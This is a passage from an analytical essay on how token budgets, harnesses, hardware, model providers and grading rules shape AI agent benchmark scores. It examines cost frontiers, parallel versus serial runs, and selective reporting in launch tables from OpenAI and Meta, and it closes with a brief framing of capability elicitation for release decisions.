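The budget mattered most in AISI's cyber tests. Only runs that used at least 10 million tokens solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks, or about six tasks if the share refers to the 71 in the paper. AISI also estimated 80% time horizons, which are like METR's but require an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. The horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

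A fixed token limit cuts off long tasks first. Across cyber and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task grew roughly as $T^{a}$, where $T$ is the time a skilled person needs and $a$ is between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens had been the only constraint, a budget 20 times as large would have multiplied the horizon by $20^{1/a}$, or between 20 and 72. The horizon actually grew by a factor of seven, so the models must also have failed long tasks for reasons that more tokens did not fix.

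AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra computing power. The evidence is strong in cybersecurity and patchy elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens and correlated that gain with the model's release date, using Kendall's τ. The correlation was 0.94 for the 71 cyber tasks, across ten models. It was 0.60 for Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, but with six models, chance could produce a correlation that high. It was close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

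Where newer models gain more from a larger budget, a low cap understates their lead. The cap is less likely to rank an old model above its successor, because the newer models also tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets. A reversal like the one in the invented table is more plausible between rival models of the same age, if one solves tasks quickly and the other is slower but keeps making progress. A reversal can also happen on some kinds of work, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

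All these curves come from one harness, and another harness could change their shape, for example by ending a run when the context window is full, as Lewis's plain configuration did. Some differences that appear to come from the harness also depend on the budget. For example, the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 closed with a larger budget per task.

### Limits in turns, tokens and dollars

Evaluators set limits in different units, and converting between them is harder than it looks. Suppose that each turn adds $a$ tokens to the conversation and the harness sends the whole conversation again every time. After $n$ turns it has sent

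$$a(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Doubling the limit from 15 turns to 30 raises the total from $120a$ to $465a$, nearly four times as much. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, found the same tendency in practice: token use often grew more than proportionally when the limit on an agent's messages rose from 15 to 30 or 50. In AISI's runs on SWE-bench Pro, a limit of 50 turns corresponded to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times the turns meant 34 times the tokens.

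Tokens are not a uniform currency either. Providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored, and more for output. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests every model in OpenCode, sets a limit of ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens per run. The weighted total is

$$n_{\text{new input}}+2\,n_{\text{output}}+0.1\,n_{\text{cached input}}.$$

A hypothetical run with 9 million cached tokens, 800,000 new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens uses 10 million tokens in total but only 2.1 million weighted tokens. Two evaluators who both announce a "5-million-token budget" could therefore allow very different amounts of work.

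Even weighted token counts only approximate cost in dollars. *Agent in a Bottle* treats an output token as twice as expensive as a new input token, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges five times as much. A common token limit also allows more money to be spent on a model with more expensive tokens. This is reasonable in a study of what models can do, but a buyer with a fixed dollar budget should want models compared under the same dollar limit.

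### One long run or several short ones

A user can spend 10 million tokens on one long run (serial spending) or on ten runs of one million each (parallel spending). With serial spending, the agent can explore, notice a mistake and recover. In parallel runs, the agent cannot use what it learned in one run to improve another, but a mistake in one does not affect the others.

Let $p(b)$ be the chance that a run with budget $b$ solves a given task. One run with the whole budget $B$ succeeds with probability $p(B)$. If the user splits the budget among $k$ independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

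$$1-\left(1-p(B/k)\right)^k.$$

Suppose a long run succeeds 60% of the time, and a short run with a tenth of the budget succeeds 10% of the time. Ten short runs will include at least one success 65% of the time, so splitting the budget is slightly better. If a short run succeeds only 5% of the time, that figure drops to 40%, and splitting is much worse.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two ways of spending each benchmark's largest token budget, averaging over the six models.

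| Benchmark | One run | At least one of ten shorter runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, an agent has to work through files or calculations, so splitting a modest budget leaves each run too short to make much progress. On the last two, a model can give a complete answer using little of the budget, so trying again is worthwhile.

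The gains in the table are available only to someone who can tell which of the ten results is right. A software team can often do this by running tests, but a patient with ten medical answers has no way to check them. Picking one at random would be no better than asking once.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench may also come partly from grading errors. A small language model marked the answers, and its marks differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with a success threshold of 0.38. These errors push the result up because the test counts a success if *any* of ten answers passes, so one overly generous mark can be enough. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because the grader was too generous about as often as it was too strict, but that would apply to an average, not to this measure.

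Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, but this is weak evidence because the test had only 12 problems. A company whose work is easy to check could therefore narrow the gap to a newer model by running an older one several times. A leaderboard that allows one attempt per task would not show this.

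### Accuracy against cost

Repeated attempts also make comparisons unfair if cost is ignored, because developers can raise their scores by paying for more model calls. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues for evaluations that control for cost for this reason. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, simple strategies such as trying again after a failed test matched elaborate agents at a much lower cost.

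The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose reliability Hardy and colleagues later analysed, put the idea into practice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports its first results, from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, coding, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. One test runner launched all the tasks and recorded every call to a model, so the costs are comparable. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the prices date from September 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date, but the relations between accuracy and cost are still useful.

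The leaderboard plots each system's accuracy against its cost and marks a cost frontier. By the usual definition, a system is on the frontier if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues apply a stricter test, which also compares each system with mixtures of other systems. Suppose system X solves 30% of tasks at $1 each, Y solves 34% at $3 and Z solves 50% at $5. Y passes the usual test, because neither X nor Z is both cheaper and more accurate. But someone who sends half of the tasks to X and half to Z also pays $3 per task on average and solves 40%, so Y fails the stricter test. The stricter test suits a company with a stream of similar tasks better than one with a single important job.

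On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens cost less than a hundredth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.1, was on it for seven. But the cheapest system is often on the frontier only because nothing else costs as little, so this doesn't show that Gemini 2.0 Flash was good. A company that needs 60% accuracy cannot use a cheap system that reaches 20%. Such a company learns more from the fact that the most expensive option was rarely the most accurate.

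Prices change quickly, which moves the cost frontier even when the models stay the same. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the cost frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the frontier for three when usage was measured in tokens instead of dollars. A buyer who reuses an old comparison should at least recalculate the costs from the token counts at current prices.

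The harness also affects how much a system costs to run, sometimes without changing its accuracy, as in the 40-fold difference in tokens that Vats and Golev reported. Liu and Han found that the size of this effect depends on the model, so a company cannot assume that the cheapest harness for one model will save as much with another.

**Reasoning effort.** Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The higher level gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. They describe higher effort in the abstract as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is a stronger claim, because the 21 combinations include ties.

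The result is a good reason to test whether more reasoning helps before paying for it. It is weak evidence that more reasoning does harm, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 about 40% of the time. The higher setting also gave the Anthropic models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, while AISI allowed its models 16,000 per call. The result is compatible with AISI's curves, which show the effect of letting an agent work for longer, not of having it think longer before each step.

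**General and specialised harnesses.** Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses built for one kind of task with a general-purpose harness. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but the general one was cheaper to run in 20 of the 24. No leaderboard includes the cost of building and maintaining a specialised harness, so a company has to add it.

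Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialised harness raises the success rate by ten percentage points, adds $0.50 to the cost of each task and takes $60,000 of engineering time. If each failure costs the company $20, the harness saves $2.00 per task in failures, or $1.50 after the higher running cost. It pays for itself after 40,000 tasks. A large support department might handle that many in a month, but a small firm may never do so.

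### How much must a failure cost before the dearer system pays?

The leaderboard's best-known cost comparison comes from Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks. Running the whole set cost $171 with GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another harness, Browser-Use. The cheaper system solved 42.3% of the tasks and the more expensive one 40.0%, according to an earlier version of Kapoor and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), so no cost of failure would justify paying nine times as much for the second system. The paper describes the result as a ninefold difference in cost for a two-point difference in accuracy, which a reader could easily take to mean that the more expensive system was more accurate.

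A company faces a trade-off if it has committed to Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because of an existing contract, and only has to choose the harness.

| Claude Sonnet 4 in | Success rate | Cost of 300 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 36.7% | $246 | $0.82 |
| Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 | $5.26 |

Let $c$ be a system's cost per task, $s$ its success rate and $F$ the loss from a failed task. The expected total cost per task is $c+(1-s)F$. By the same reasoning as for raising a spending limit, the dearer system, with subscript 2, is the better choice if

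$$F>\frac{c_2-c_1}{s_2-s_1}.$$

Browser-Use costs $4.44 more per task than the other harness, and its success rate is 3.3 points higher, or ten more tasks in 300. The extra spending is therefore worthwhile only if a failed task costs more than about $133. Few failures on everyday web tasks would cost that much. If the agent fails to find a cheaper hotel, a person can spend ten minutes looking for one, but missing a visa application deadline might well cost more than $133.

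The threshold is less precise than it looks because calculating it means dividing by the gap between the two systems, which is small and uncertain. If the systems get different results on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is about three points. The true gap could then be anywhere from nine points in favour of Browser-Use, which would lower the threshold to about $50, to two points in favour of SeeAct, in which case paying more would bring no benefit. When two systems are nearly level, a buyer should treat the threshold as a rough guide, or pick the cheaper system until there is better evidence.

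The calculation also uses the same cost, $F$, for every failure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a benchmark scores an agent zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details. If a harness makes the agent ask for help when it is unsure, its failures may do little damage, and that agent could be the better choice even with a lower success rate. To allow for this, a company would replace $(1-s)F$ with the average loss from each system's failures, which it can learn only by looking at what went wrong in the runs.

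Someone who can recognise a good result could instead run Claude Sonnet 4 six times in SeeAct for the price of one attempt in Browser-Use. Unless nearly the same tasks fail every time, the extra attempts would probably raise the success rate by more than the 3.3 points that Browser-Use adds. This doesn't work for tasks such as booking a flight, where each attempt has consequences.

The threshold applies only to Claude Sonnet 4, because the best harness in this test also depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

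### Are full curves too expensive?

Cost is an obvious objection to measuring performance across a range of budgets, since evaluators can barely afford to measure it at one. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000. Larger budgets cost even more. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of $60 for an AISI cyber evaluation with up to 50 million tokens. If that limit applied to each run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost up to $21,300 for one model. Smaller evaluators could not afford this for every new release.

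The objection is weaker than these figures suggest, for two reasons. An evaluator doesn't need a separate experiment for each budget, because the results for every lower budget can be worked out from runs with a high limit, as in AISI's formula. Many runs also stop long before the limit. On SWE-bench Pro, when the harness told models whether their answers were right, 68.7% of runs ended with a correct answer and 31.0% ended because the model kept repeating itself. Only 0.3% used up their 30 million tokens. More runs reached the limit on Terminal-Bench, where about a third of those without feedback used up the budget.

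Using one long run to estimate an agent's performance at lower budgets assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a tighter limit. That is reasonable if the agent does not know its limit. But in *Agent in a Bottle*, the agent can check its remaining time and tokens at any point, so it may plan a long project with a large budget and settle for a quick solution with a small one. The first million tokens of a five-million-token run would then be weak evidence of how it would use a budget of one million. An evaluator who gives agents this information has to test each budget separately.

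It is also hard to tell when a curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if its final slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They measure that slope between half the maximum budget and the full budget, where the threshold amounts to a gain of 0.3 points. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, that is one or two more successful runs, so a label such as "still improving at the limit" can depend on a single lucky success. AISI is working on ways to predict results at high budgets from lower-budget runs. This would help, but the predictions would be at least as uncertain as the slopes they are based on.

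Most publishers of scores don't report the budget, even though reporting it is free. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. In June 2026, the AI researcher Noam Brown called on evaluators to report inference budgets. If the budget and average cost appeared next to each score, a company could at least see whether the score was achieved at a budget it can afford.

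## What do published scores leave out?

To use a published score, a reader needs to know the budget, the harness and its version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the hardware, the provider that served the model, any tasks the evaluator dropped, and the grading rule. If a source omits any of these, the reader may mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference between models.

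Collecting scores from several sources does not solve the problem. When Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a company relying on earlier results could have compared at most three of the listed models on seven of its nine benchmarks without mixing harnesses.

### Harness, prompts and tools

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that.

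Two tables from Meta show how changing the harness can affect a comparison. Both include DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks. In August 2026, Meta paired nearly every model with a different harness, according to Agentpedia, a guide for developers. In September, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gave new scores for two of those models without naming a harness.

| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
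|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.0% (in Claude Code) | 74.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 59.3% (in Muse Code) | 55.0% |
| Lead of Opus 5 | 5.7 points | 19.0 points |

Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), an article on a developers' blog, offers a likely explanation. Meta took the September scores of the older and rival models from the benchmark's public leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. Opus therefore seems to have scored nine points lower in its developer's own product than in this minimal harness. Reasoning effort may also have differed between the two tables, so the harness may not explain the whole change.

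The version of the harness matters when a developer updates it together with the model. OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as users had experienced with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also made the Codex harness faster, so people who kept the older model could presumably get some of the gain.

Prompts matter less on simple tests than on agent tests. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on 198 science questions, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain the whole range. In agent tests, prompts can include instructions on how to work. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI instructed Astra to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it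 did not optimise the prompt for the test, but its footnote covers only Astra, so readers cannot tell whether the other models received similar instructions.

Access to tools can change what a test measures. An agent with web access may find the answers online, as most of the DeepSeek and Qwen agents did in Liu and Han's early runs. Letting an agent run code may also turn a reasoning test into a programming test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, let Astra run code while it played unfamiliar games, and the model wrote simulators and search programs for them. The foundation points out that its human testers had no such tools.

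### Attempts, limits and missing tasks

Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. OpenAI published all four numbers. If it had published only Astra's one-attempt score and Sol's four-attempt score, Astra's lead would have looked like 19 points instead of 32.

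Even a first-attempt score depends on which run the evaluator reports. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Scores varied between repeats with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

Each score in OpenAI's launch table is the highest "at any effort". Suppose six effort levels were equally good and each measured score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the six scores would then exceed the true success rate by 1.9 points on average. A developer that tested a rival at only one level would give its own model that advantage by chance.

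A limit on turns can affect a score even more. In OpenAI's table, Sol scores 5.5% and Astra 39.0% on 20 recent browser flaws. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's result an artefact of the 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With that higher score for Sol, Astra's score is about 3.4 times Sol's instead of about seven times.

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks because their infrastructure cannot run them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for this reason. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it does on the other 23. A lead of two or three points between models could therefore depend on the missing tasks.

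### Grading rules

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer over long tasks. Meta reports two scores for each model, one that gives credit for partly finished work and one that counts only complete successes. Claude Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9% with partial credit, but trails it by 31.4% to 32.0% when only complete successes count. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but a developer could have claimed the lead for either model by publishing only the score that favored it. The choice of score also changes how ready the technology looks, since a reader who sees only the partial-credit results could greatly overestimate the usefulness of agents that finish about a third of their tasks.

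### Hardware

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of hardware by running the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own allotment of processor time and memory. The software that manages containers has two settings: how much to reserve for a container, and how much the container may use before the software kills it. Terminal-Bench recommends one amount per task, and Anthropic had used it for both settings. The software therefore killed any container that briefly needed slightly more memory, which ended the run. The benchmark's official leaderboard uses a provider that lets containers briefly exceed their allotment.

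| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No detectable change |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but hardly raised the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond that point, success rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because agents were using the extra memory to solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

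In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install a large set of data-science libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The hardware could therefore change which model scores higher, although Anthropic reports no such reversal in the overall scores.

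The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

In July 2026, Meta stated that it had limited an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.1, to six processor cores and 8 GB of memory on every Terminal-Bench 2.1 task. A forum user, GodelNumbering, considers the results disqualified because none of the 89 tasks officially allows six cores and only eight allow 8 GB. Anthropic's experiment, however, suggests that the extra resources would matter mainly on tasks where they far exceeded the recommended amount. Outsiders could raise the objection only because Meta had disclosed the limits.

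### Who served the model

Companies that serve the same open-weight model do not always serve it equally well. Epoch AI ran several such models on the 198 science questions through different providers, four times each, and found gaps between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3.

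In this test, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the request still failed after three retries. For its regular benchmark results, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. The gaps therefore overstate the differences a careful evaluator would find, but a customer whose agent runs into the same errors would still lose work. Epoch AI describes the harness as the biggest influence on scores in one passage and the provider as the biggest in another. It measured the two mostly on different benchmarks, so its data do not show which matters more.

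The interface to the model can also have a large effect on its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through its own interface than through the widely used one that OpenAI introduced. A reader who isn't told which interface was used could mistake a connection problem for a weak model.

A provider may also answer some requests with a different model. Anthropic's filters block some questions about topics such as cybersecurity and biology before they reach its Claude Fable models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code automatically sent the blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 during tests of Fable 5 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry. An evaluator who overlooked that entry would have counted Opus's answers as Fable's.

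The independent tester Vals AI measured the effect for Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.0% if every attempt in which a substitute helped counts as a failure. Substitutes helped in 23 of the 267 attempts, and the difference in scores implies that 16 of those attempts succeeded. The higher score is relevant to a customer who keeps the substitutes switched on. The lower score is better for judging what Fable itself does for that customer, but it understates what Fable could do without the filters.

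### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, one of the foundation's puzzle benchmarks, puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and goals by trying things, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The score therefore depends heavily on what the harness lets the model remember between actions.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced long histories with a compact version, Sol's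 score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on its semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the two features OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results and the total costs, which are rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars.

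| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | **62.7%** | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

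Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort, and it cost less to run. A buyer would also draw different conclusions about effort from the two setups, because the effort setting changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only three with the adapter.

ARC Prize disclosed nearly everything a reader could want: both scores, the effort levels, the costs and what each harness preserves. It treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between developers, and the adapter score as a measure of how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It also said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

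OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. In a footnote, it explained that it had used its own harness, with two settings changed to match real use better, and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. But in its table, OpenAI put that score next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness, and left out Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

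That row gives Astra a lead of 92 points over Sol. In the Standard harness the lead is 55 points, and the other 37 come from giving only Astra the better harness. A fair comparison would also need Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. If that score tripled, as it did on the public games, Sol would reach about 22% and Astra would still lead by 77 points.

The comparison with Opus is less clear. The Next Web article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions an Nvidia harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If that result holds up under the same conditions, Opus with a good harness might be close to Astra.

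Much of the press repeated the unequal comparison. The Next Web admits that its launch report compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, also from The Next Web, reported that Astra had reached human parity on a benchmark OpenAI "did not administer". The foundation did run the test, but Astra reached parity with the adapter, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. OpenAI's announcement quotes a member of the foundation on this result without naming the harness, so reporters who relied on the announcement had little reason to mention it.

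Other writers reported both results on the first day. Buntz (2026) put them in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the software developer Simon Willison included their costs. The Next Web's later headline gives the harness too much credit. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features, so the harness alone cannot produce 99.9%.

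### What the September launch tables state

The table below shows which conditions OpenAI and Meta reported with their results. A developer that gave information for one benchmark may not have given it for the others.

| Condition | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | For ARC-AGI-3 and a safety test, but not for the main coding tests | Not stated |
| Prompts | For FrontierCode | Not stated |
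| Tools | For two tests | Not stated |
| Attempts | For SRE-Bench | Not stated |
| Budget | Best score at any effort; turn or time limits for two cyber tests | Effort level of every model |
| Hardware | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access to the model | OpenAI's research environment or its public interface | Not stated |
| Excluded tasks | Offline subset of OSWorld 2.0 | Not stated |
| Grading | For HealthBench | Both rules for OSWorld 2.0 |

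Meta gives more detail in a separate evaluation report. According to Tenten, Meta used mini-SWE-agent for DeepSWE and an internal framework for Terminal-Bench. Rivals' scores came from Meta's own runs, public leaderboards or the rivals themselves. Meta acknowledges that its settings for other companies' models may not have been the best. It gives no margin of error for its DeepSWE score of 75.4%, which is 1.4 points ahead of Opus 5.

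Meta's table shows Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort, a setting that was not yet available on launch day, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The difference looked minor on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives 62 for maximum effort and 61 for the best setting then available. On OSWorld 2.0, however, maximum effort scored 66.9% and the best available setting scored 57.2%, according to IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026). Meta has since released the maximum setting.

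Meta compared that 66.9% with 47.6% for Muse Spark 1.2 at the lower effort setting. At equal effort, the new version gained 9.6 points, so half of the apparent 19-point improvement came from the higher setting.

Anthropic reported margins of error for Claude Fable 5.1 on at least one benchmark. Vellum, a software vendor that reproduces part of Anthropic's table, gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on that benchmark and its predecessor scored 24.7%, a difference much too large to be noise. In Fable's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic also disclosed changes to two other benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and a design test called BenchCAD. In its own table, OpenAI used Anthropic's scores from the modified version of BenchCAD, but for OSWorld 2.0 it used Claude scores from the official settings.

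Combining launch tables can mislead badly. Both OpenAI and Meta report results on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

| Model | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 46.7% |

Astra beats Opus by 14.5 points in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark trails Opus slightly in Meta's, which suggests that Astra is better than Muse Spark. Merging the columns would instead put Muse Spark eight points ahead of Astra. Opus's score differs by 23 points between the tables and Sol's by 29, and neither developer's page explains why. The developers may have used different harnesses, task versions or grading rules.

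OpenAI also changed scores after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered metrics. Astra's listed rate of false claims on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on FrontierMath's hardest tier went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8%. The FrontierMath scores all fit a set of 41 problems, which would make the ten-point drop a difference of four problems.

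OpenAI told Forlini that scores vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They note that Astra's system card omits the number of items in the internal test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes normal but wants companies to explain them.

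The evidence does not show which explanation is right. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI reversed several that had favoured Astra. One change was to the ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.9% in the published version. In the foundation's results, 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort, so OpenAI probably just replaced the result at one setting with the best result at any setting.

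### When a developer may use its own harness

Developers have good reasons to test a model in their own harness. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and both ChatGPT and Codex preserve it, so a harness that discards it tests the model in conditions many customers never encounter. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that it trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding agent, Muse Code, to get the best performance from the pair.

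Such a score is legitimate as a claim about the system if the developer describes the harness and customers can use the same one. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter meets this condition because it relies on documented features that any developer can call. To compare the system with rivals, the developer should also state each rival's harness and either test all the models in a shared one or give each rival a comparably good one. OpenAI's footnote supported 99.9% as Astra's score in that harness, but not the 92-point gap over Sol.

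OpenAI also recommends comparing models with tests that use its preferred settings. This makes sense for a company that will use Codex or build on the same features. A company whose own software keeps only short notes between steps would learn more from the Standard score.

Disclosing which harness was used does not make a score valid if the harness gives the model answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that one benchmark's official harness contained examples from the benchmark itself, so a model could score well by copying them.

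## Can a release decision rest on one harness and one budget?

A company buying a model knows which harness and budget it will use, but a developer about to release one does not know what its users will build, so the developer's testers have to stand in for those users. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this human-bounding elicitation. The testers prompt the model, fine-tune it and build harnesses around it to find out what a human adversary could get it to do. Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the separate worry that inputs after release might "unlock" dangerous behaviour.

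Let $U$ be the set of harnesses and budgets within users' reach. For a capability threshold $\tau$, the developer needs to know whether

$$S^*_U(m)=\max_{(h,b)\in U}S(m,h,b)\ \ge\ \tau.$$

False reassurance occurs when the measured score is below $\tau$ but $S^*_U$ is not. The opposite error, overstatement, can occur when evaluators test outside $U$, for example in a harness that few others could build. They may then measure a score above $\tau$ even though no likely user could reach $\tau$.

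### False reassurance and overstatement

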